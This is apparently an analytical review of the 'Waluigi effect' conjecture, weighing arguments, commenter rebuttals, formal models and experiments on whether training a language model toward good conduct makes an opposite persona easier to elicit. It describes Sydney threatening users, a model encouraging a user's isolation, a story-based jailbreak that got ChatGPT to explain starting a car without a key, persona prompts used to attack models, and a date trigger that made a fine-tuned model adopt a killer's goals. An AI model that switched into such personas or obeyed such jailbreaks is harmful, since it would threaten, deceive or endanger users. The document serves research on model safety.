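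Nardo accepted that the commenters might be right about the mathematics, but suggested that training has probably eliminated the waluigis that slip half the time, leaving only those that are deceptive from the start, each with its own trigger phrase. Good behavior would then be almost no evidence against them. However, the limit set by the starting weight still applies, because it doesn't depend on how often a waluigi slips. The change also weakens the conjecture, because a long conversation would matter only by giving the user more chances to say the phrase.

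The refutation assumes that the model gives some weight to a character that behaves well forever, which another commenter questioned. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing guarantees that its predictions give any weight to such a character. If every character it can express has at least a small fixed chance of a bad line at each step, a bad line will eventually come, though it could take a very long time. At one chance in a million per reply, it takes about 690,000 replies for the chance of at least one bad line to reach 50%.

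### Limited memory

A language model also can't remember an unlimited conversation, since it uses only the text in its context window. One commenter defended the conjecture on these grounds, using a window of ten outputs. However long the conversation has run, the model has at most ten As as evidence, so the waluigi's weight never falls below

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2^{10}} = \frac{1}{1{,}025}$$

The chance that the next output is B is half of that, or 1 in 2,050. At that rate, B has an even chance of appearing within about 1,400 further outputs and will almost certainly appear eventually. The commenter also assumed that a waluigi outputs only B after its first B. Under that assumption, the window always contains a B from then on, and the luigi can't return.

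The reply is correct for this example, but each output added to the window roughly doubles the wait, so a window of twenty outputs raises it from 1,400 to about 1.45 million. A waluigi that slips rarely is harder to rule out. If it outputs B only once in 100 times, ten As lower its weight only from 50% to 47%, and a B has an even chance of appearing within about 146 outputs. With a window of 1,000 outputs, that wait rises to about 1.6 million. Real models probably use their memory less efficiently than these calculations assume, since Bigelow and colleagues found that each further example in a prompt counts for less than the one before.

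The claim that collapse is permanent assumes that a revealed waluigi never outputs A again. Suppose instead that it keeps outputting A and B equally often. Eventually it produces ten As in a row, the last B drops out of the window, and the model returns to its earlier state, in which the waluigi has a probability of 1 in 1,025. This takes 2,046 outputs on average, and the next B then takes 2,050, so the chatbot would spend about half its time in each state. A limited window removes evidence of bad behavior as well as good. Another commenter made a similar point about stories. While the character's turn from good to bad is still in the window, a return requires a plot in which someone goes from good to bad and back. Once the turn has dropped out, the return requires only a plot in which a bad character reforms, which is more common.

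Nardo agreed that a finite context window favors characters that a short text can establish, and so favors waluigis over luigis, but conceded that the transitions "aren't inevitable". The revised claim treats the chatbot as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Here the state is the text in the window. Waluigis are approximately absorbing classes, groups of states that the process seldom leaves. Nardo noted that there are others, such as repeating one word endlessly. If a chatbot were ten times as likely to fall into that loop as to turn into a waluigi, about ten conversations in eleven would end in the loop.

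Commenters also disagreed about whether collapse happens in practice. One recalled waluigis emerging too soon for GPT-3's limited memory to explain. Another had never seen it happen and suspected that people had selected the short examples.

### Good characters who behave badly

Nardo's argument also requires that a luigi never act like a waluigi. A commenter objected that fiction contains many apparently bad characters who turn out to be good, such as Captain Renault, the corrupt police chief in *Casablanca*, and Da Shi, the rough-mannered detective in *The Three-Body Problem*. The commenter proposed using this kind of plot to make a hostile chatbot friendly again. The user would congratulate it on having fooled its creators into thinking it was unfriendly, then keep talking to it as a friend.

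Nardo replied that some luigis in the mixture are only pretending to have gone bad, but guessed that their weight is small. But a small weight can grow again. Suppose a luigi would say a certain rude line one time in 1,000 and a waluigi would say it half the time. The line multiplies the odds in favor of the waluigi by 500. If each polite line afterwards is twice as likely from a luigi as from a waluigi, nine of them cancel the effect.

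Nardo also argued that a double agent is still deceptive and will still give out forbidden information. This is a good reason not to be reassured by the possibility that a rogue character is secretly good. But the argument covers only what the character does while it is acting badly, and the collapse conjecture is that the character never stops acting badly.

If a chatbot turns bad with probability $a$ at each reply and returns with probability $b$, the share of its replies that it eventually spends in the bad state is

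$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If the chance of switching to the opposite character, $a$, is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of returning, $b$, is zero, the long-run share of conversations in the opposite character is 100%. If $b$ is 1 in 10, the share is about 1%. The conjecture therefore depends on $b$ being close to zero, and training can influence $b$. One commenter expected most of the problem to disappear if the training data showed an AI assistant correcting itself after small lapses, because the model would learn that assistants don't follow the plots of human stories. Qi and colleagues later trained a model in a similar way, on answers that start out harmful and then switch to refusals, and it became far better at recovering from a harmful opening.

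### The Sydney episode

Nardo's evidence came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. In *AI #1*, the blogger Zvi writes that it was supposed to be a friendly search assistant but often behaved quite differently. The incident that drew attention to it began when Marvin von Hagen posted its rules on Twitter. When the chatbot came across his posts, it told him that its rules were more important than not harming him. In another conversation, a user asked when the new *Avatar* film was showing, and the chatbot became hostile while arguing about whether the film had come out.

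In a collection of these conversations, Nardo saw the chatbot switch from polite to rude but never back again. Nardo explained this by saying that polite people are always polite while rude people are sometimes polite, so a rude reply rules out the polite character but a polite reply doesn't rule out the rude one. But if rude people are sometimes polite, a chatbot that had turned rude should still have given some polite replies. If it did so half the time, it would give five rude replies in a row only once in 32 cases. Unbroken rudeness fits better with a character that stops pretending to be polite, which Nardo's explanation doesn't predict.

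The pattern could also come from how people gathered the examples. The collection contained the most striking cases of bad behavior, so a conversation in which the chatbot apologized and found the film times was less likely to be included. Users may also have stopped or kept arguing once the chatbot became hostile. While the quarrel remains in the context, the model is likely to continue it, whether or not it could still return to the polite character.

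A commenter who looked at the same examples found them mixed and reported that ChatGPT was hard to keep in a waluigi state, but hadn't tested this rigorously. Another used the story from Nardo's essay to get ChatGPT to explain how to start a car without its key, but when the story continued, the chatbot wouldn't discuss other forbidden subjects. Nardo attributed this to the added text, in which the character has to prove his loyalty twice on one page. That is unusual in fiction, so the model was less likely to continue the text as a story. If this is right, a chatbot that has collapsed into a waluigi can return to its usual character as soon as the conversation stops reading like the kind of story that produced the waluigi.

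Nobody outside the companies knew how Microsoft's chatbot had been trained, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about other chatbots. In *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, the software developer Willison shared a comment by the writer Gwern Branwen, who suspected that Microsoft had licensed an advanced model from OpenAI without the RLHF used for ChatGPT and had rushed it out to get ahead of Google. OpenAI might not have wanted to share its years of user feedback. Branwen later updated the comment to say that the guess had been right.

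On that account, Sydney was closer to a base model with a prompt than to a chatbot with full safety training. Its behavior could still support the collapse conjecture for prompted models, such as the one in Nardo's croissant example, but it would not show that safety training leaves a latent waluigi or that a model with full safety training would stay hostile. Sydney could also bring web pages into its context, including reports of its own conduct, and these could have made a hostile character more likely regardless of the conversation's length.

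### Drift in later measurements

Lu and colleagues provide better evidence, because they measured persona drift at every turn. Some of their conversations look like a collapse. In one, a user pressed Qwen 3 32B about whether it was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but its projection on the Assistant Axis fell as the user kept insisting, and stayed low to the end. When the user mentioned worried relatives, Qwen called the user a pioneer and said the user was not losing touch with reality. In another, a user who was hiding a traumatic experience decided never to talk to anyone else, and Qwen promised to be with them forever.

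In these cases the change was gradual, whereas Nardo expected a single line to be enough to cause it. The character that emerged was also not the Assistant's opposite in any simple sense, since it did harm by agreeing with the user too readily, while Sydney threatened people and argued with them.

The model could also return to the Assistant character, as it did when the user asked the insider-trading broker ordinary questions. If it had been trapped in the other character, it would not have responded so readily to the latest message. A user can still keep a model away from the Assistant by sending more messages of the same kind, as the user who asked about consciousness did.

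Length alone produced little drift in coding and writing conversations of up to 15 turns. *ContextEcho* found drift in much longer sessions, but mostly not toward an opposite character. Lu and colleagues also cite a study in which models drifted from characters assigned in the system prompt within a few turns, as their attention to the prompt weakened. An assigned villain might fade in the same way, making a return to the default character more likely as the conversation goes on.

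Lu and colleagues' curves for each topic average 100 conversations, and an average can fall smoothly even if each conversation changes suddenly at a different turn. The individual cases suggest that the change really is gradual, but there are only a few. The conversations are also too short to rule out a collapse that has a small chance of happening at each reply. At the rate in the ten-output example, 1 in 2,050 per reply, fewer than one conversation in a hundred would collapse within 15 turns.

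## Tests and formal models of the Waluigi conjecture

To test the Waluigi conjecture, researchers need the same model before and after training toward some property. They also have to name the opposite property in advance and measure how much prompting it takes to bring it out, for example by the number of examples needed in a many-shot prompt.

Tests also need a control for chat training itself, which teaches a model to follow instructions, including instructions to play a character. Zhou and colleagues found that training often strengthened the effect of ordinary personas. Suppose a base model needs 20 examples before it writes cruel replies half the time, and only 12 after training for kindness. This looks like a Waluigi effect. But if the same amount of chat training without lessons in kindness also lowers the number to 12, the lessons did not cause the drop.

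Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Some earlier measurements come close if harmful conduct counts as the opposite of harmlessness, and most go against the conjecture. Anil and colleagues found that training raised the number of examples needed to elicit harmful behavior, and Arora and colleagues found that it lowered the prior on unsafe behavior. The main exception is Wolf and colleagues' indirect estimate that bad text in a prompt has more effect after RLHF, which could mean that a shorter prompt is enough.

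### The good Terminator and the bad one

Betley and colleagues, who had earlier reported emergent misalignment, describe the result that looks most like a waluigi in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). They fine-tuned a model on conduct that matched the machine that protects a boy in the second *Terminator* film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the machine in the first film, which is of the same type but travels back to 1984 to kill the boy's mother.

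Su and colleagues put the malicious answers for their persona switch into the training data themselves. In this experiment, the training data showed only the good machine, but the model also produced the bad one. A single date was enough to trigger it, much as Nardo's argument from complexity predicts.

But the model had almost certainly seen text about both films in pretraining. If fine-tuning taught it that it was the Terminator, the date in the prompt indicated which film it was in. On this reading, fine-tuning selected a character that already had a well-known evil version, rather than creating an opposite, and the prompt elicited the evil version.

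The two explanations predict different results for other characters and cues. If training toward good conduct creates its own opposite, a kind character with no known counterpart should also turn cruel under some short cue, even one that doesn't refer to a story. If the model is recalling a character, only cues that point to the bad version should work, and a model that knows only the second film should not respond to 1984. Recall is the simpler explanation, because the goals that emerged were those of a particular character in a particular year.

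The result still supports a limited form of the conjecture. An ordinary chat model presumably would not start planning a murder when a user mentions 1984, so fine-tuning on good conduct probably made this bad character easier to elicit. How far this applies to the Assistant depends on whether it also has a well-known evil counterpart.

### Accounts of misbehaving AI

Fiction has several AIs that behave badly, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how text about AI affects a model's later behavior. The study pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Others were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI facing a high-stakes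 choice behaved either well or badly. For some models, these documents appeared only late in pretraining.

All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The test had 2,671 two-option questions, such as whether to build a successor loyal to its developers or to the AI's own goals. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Before safety training | After safety training |
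|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Bad AI added in the last tenth or so | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Bad AI added in a short final stage | 73.5 | 45.7 |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Good AI added in the last tenth or so | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Good AI added in a short final stage | 0.9 | 15.2 |

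The first column supports the premise that a model learns how an AI behaves partly from what people write about AI, but it counts against Nardo's argument that a rule suggests its own violation. The documents about good AI often describe the AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, yet they cut the rate from 44.7% to 9.2%. On 1,503 questions from sources that no synthetic document covered, the rate fell from 39.6% to 5.9%.

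The second column is harder to explain. The model trained on documents about bad AI throughout pretraining behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, while the models trained on such documents only late behaved worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for later training to target. They trained only one model per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

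Safety training raised the rate in the last row from 0.9% to 15.2%, which a supporter of the conjecture might cite as evidence. But the same training lowered the rate of the model that read ordinary text, so it seems to have pulled very good and very bad models toward the middle. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch between the safety data, which dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests, and the questions, which dealt with deception and the pursuit of power.

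The researchers rewrote public-domain fiction to include admirable AI characters, for example by giving *Huckleberry Finn* a steadfast AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the synthetic documents did. The synthetic documents resembled the test questions more closely, and much of a story concerns its plot and setting. All these tests measured what a model chooses by default, so they can't show how much prompting it would take to bring out a bad AI.

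### A proof that strengthening one character raises another

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive a Waluigi effect mathematically. They treat a model as a combination of characters, each of which is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next tokens. The model's own distribution is

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

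where $P_i(o)$ is the probability that character $i$ gives to outcome $o$, the weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1, and $Z$ rescales the result so that the probabilities do too.

Nardo's superposition and the Bayesian models average the characters' probabilities, whereas this formula multiplies them. Suppose a luigi gives a harmful reply 1% of the time and a waluigi 64%, and each has half the weight. Averaging gives 32.5%. Multiplying gives about 12%, because a very low probability from one character greatly lowers the result. Multiplying makes sense because a network's last layer adds up scores for each token before converting them into probabilities, which has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. But the proof then concerns a different kind of combination from the one Nardo described.

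Lee and colleagues prove that every character can be better off in the combination than alone only if there are three or more outcomes. They judge how well off a character is by the log probability it gives to the outcomes. They also prove that this shared benefit persists under any sufficiently small change to the model, and they therefore assume that fine-tuning changes the model only slightly. This assumption has some basis in practice, because developers often penalize fine-tuning for moving far from the original model.

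To follow the proof, let $v_i(o)$ be $\log P_i(o)$ minus its average under $P$. It is positive for outcomes that character $i$ favors more than usual. If training changes the weights by small amounts $\Delta\beta_i$, the model changes by approximately

$$\log\frac{P'(o)}{P(o)} \approx \sum_i \Delta\beta_i\, v_i(o)$$

The overlap between two characters is $\langle v_i, v_j\rangle = \sum_o P(o)\,v_i(o)\,v_j(o)$, which is positive if they tend to favor the same outcomes and negative if they oppose each other. Write $H$ for the luigi and $\lVert v_H\rVert$ for the square root of its overlap with itself. Now raise the luigi's weight by $\delta$, and require the typical size of the change in the model to stay below $\varepsilon$. Taking the overlap of both sides with $v_H$ gives, approximately,

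$$\delta\lVert v_H\rVert^2 + \sum_{i \neq H}\Delta\beta_i\,\langle v_i, v_H\rangle \le \varepsilon\lVert v_H\rVert$$

If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\delta\lVert v_H\rVert$, the sum must be negative, so either a character that opposes the luigi gains weight or one that agrees with it loses weight.

For example, suppose $\lVert v_H\rVert$ is 1 and a single waluigi has an overlap of −0.5 with the luigi. If the luigi's weight rises by 0.10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the waluigi's weight has to rise by at least 0.16, provided that no character that agrees with the luigi loses weight. The total weight of neutral characters, whose overlap with the luigi is zero, would then have to fall by 0.26.

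Lee and colleagues state the strongest form of the result for a model with one waluigi in which no other character loses weight. That case can't occur, because the weights always add up to 1, so if the luigi gains weight and no other character loses any, the waluigi must lose some. Their definition doesn't allow neutral characters to lose weight, but the result holds only if they can. This problem doesn't affect the general inequality.

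### How well the proof fits training

The proof fixes how much weight the luigi gains and limits how much the model can change. The waluigi gains weight because these two constraints conflict. Training does not have this conflict because it rewards outputs and sets no separate target for the luigi's weight. Under a tight limit on change, the luigi could gain less weight without the waluigi gaining any.

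The limit also excludes the changes developers most want. By Lee and colleagues' approximation, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new model and the old is about $\varepsilon^2/2$, or 0.0002 in the example. Cutting the probability of a harmful answer's first token from one half to one in 10,000 takes a divergence of about 0.69, over 3,000 times as much. Where the limit holds, the model's outputs hardly change, so the waluigi's extra weight would matter only if some prompt could later separate it from the luigi, and the proof does not show that such a prompt exists.

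It is also unclear what the luigi and waluigi characters correspond to in a model. Lee and colleagues prove that any model's distribution can be split into any number of distinct components, so whether a waluigi exists can depend on how someone chooses to divide the model. They call the analysis a theoretical baseline and describe "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names for components that need not correspond to any persona or circuit inside a network. A component counts as a waluigi if it favors different outcomes from the luigi, even if it is merely dull.

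### Bringing out the bad character first

Lee and colleagues also argue that developers should bring out the waluigi and then suppress it, instead of only rewarding the luigi. Let $A$ be the set of bad outcomes, and let $g(o)$ be $1 - P(A)$ for outcomes in $A$ and $-P(A)$ for all others. A small change of size $\varepsilon$ in the model's log probabilities changes the probability of a bad outcome by approximately the inner product of $g$ and that change. Training can move the model only along combinations of its characters' profiles $v_i$, so the largest reduction is $\varepsilon$ times the length of the part of $g$ that lies in the span of these profiles.

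A newly elicited waluigi adds a profile. Let $u$ be the part of it that the existing profiles can't express, and $G$ the length of the part of $g$ that they can. The largest reduction becomes

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{G^2 + \frac{\langle g, u\rangle^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2}}$$

which exceeds $\varepsilon G$ whenever $u$ has any overlap with $g$. Suppose 20% of outcomes are bad, $G$ is 0.24, the new term under the root is $0.32^2$, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Without the waluigi, training can lower the rate to 17.6%. With it, training can lower the rate to 16%.

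The algebra is right, but it gives no special role to a bad character. The overlap with $u$ is squared, so its sign doesn't matter, and a new good character whose profile the others couldn't express would help just as much. The comparison also assumes that both strategies start from the same 20% rate of bad outcomes, although bringing out the waluigi means teaching the model to misbehave, which would normally raise that rate.

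Tice and colleagues' results are a rough check on the theorem, although their models changed far more than it allows. Adding text about bad AI throughout pretraining and then applying safety training resembles eliciting a behavior and then suppressing it. Models trained this way did better than models trained on ordinary text (26.9% against 34.9%, lower is better). But adding the same text late did worse than ordinary text, and adding text about good AI did better than either.

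### Inoculation prompting

A more practical method also brings out the bad character during training, but doesn't then train against it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tune a model on data that contains an unwanted trait, with a system prompt that asks for it. When they remove the prompt, the trait mostly disappears. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the system prompt in training said that the model always speaks Spanish, the finished model almost never answered in Spanish, though it still often wrote in capitals.

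They then applied the method to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, on cheating at tasks and on unpopular tastes in art and music. Models trained with a prompt that described them as a malicious, evil assistant showed much less broad misconduct once the prompt was removed than models trained without it. The prompted models still learned the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code. By Nardo's reasoning, describing the Assistant as evil throughout training might instead seem a good way to summon an evil one.

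Tan and colleagues explain that the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, express a similar idea mathematically. They assume that training raises the rate of a trait until it reaches the level that the training signal rewards. If that level is 90%, a model that shows the trait 5% of the time has 85 points to gain. If a prompt already raises the rate to 70%, the model has only 20 points to gain, and less of the trait will carry over to other situations. Their theory predicts that prompts which bring out the trait more strongly will leave less of it after training.

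Safety training can keep prompts from bringing out bad behavior. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts, which were meant to protect the model from emergent misalignment, often failed to bring out the behavior, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests. From ten rewordings, the researchers chose one that asked the model to play a villainous adviser, which brought out more misconduct. Others use this kind of persona prompt to attack models.

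### How the inoculated trait returns

Inoculated models still have the trait after the prompt is removed. Tan and colleagues found that several system prompts could still bring out broad misconduct in these models, including one they had not used in training. That prompt only described the model as writing insecure code and did not ask for malice.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, measured this return before and after training. Late in the pretraining of a 120-billion-parameter model, they added documents describing AIs that misbehave only in a special context, identified by an invented word. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in that context. They tested it with ordinary prompts and with prompts that mentioned a similar context without the invented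 word.

| System prompt in the test | Dangerous advice | Broader misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 21% | 17% |
| Assistant in "sandbox" mode | 38% | 27% |
| Assistant in "simulation" mode | 43% | 33% |
| Assistant in "quarantine" mode | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, all four prompts gave 0% and 2%. Without the special documents, the same fine-tuning gave 49% and 41% under the ordinary prompt, so one related word undid most of the protection. A test of the conjecture requires this kind of comparison, and training did make bad conduct easier to prompt. But the bad conduct came from thousands of examples of dangerous advice, not from training toward good conduct.

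Two of their other findings relate to the idea that forbidding something can suggest it. When they used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on written answers, a prompt that denied the special context often still brought out misconduct, though the effect varied widely between runs. Adding more of the special documents helped only up to a point. The model gave dangerous advice 26% of the time with 300 million tokens of them, but 38% of the time with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn the described misconduct more readily than the condition attached to it, but they did not test this.

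Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI also mentioned misconduct and worked well. In those documents, the AI considers the bad option and rejects it, while in O'Brien and colleagues' documents, the AI carries out the bad act and a note explains why. The character's actions may matter more than whether the text mentions the bad act.

### Which version survives

The strong version of the Waluigi conjecture holds that training toward a good property generally makes its opposite easier to elicit. No experiment directly supports this, and most measurements of harmful behavior are evidence against it. The formal model doesn't support it either, because the waluigi in that model results from a restriction that ordinary training doesn't impose.

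A narrower version of the conjecture is plausible. Training a model toward a good character can make a bad one easier to elicit if the model already knows the two as a pair and a short cue distinguishes them, as the year does for the good and bad Terminators. The bad character then comes from the pretraining text, and the later training creates the link to it. Fiction about rogue AI may have given the Assistant such a counterpart, but this is still an open question, and no experiment has yet found a cue that works on the Assistant as the year 1984 worked on the Terminator.
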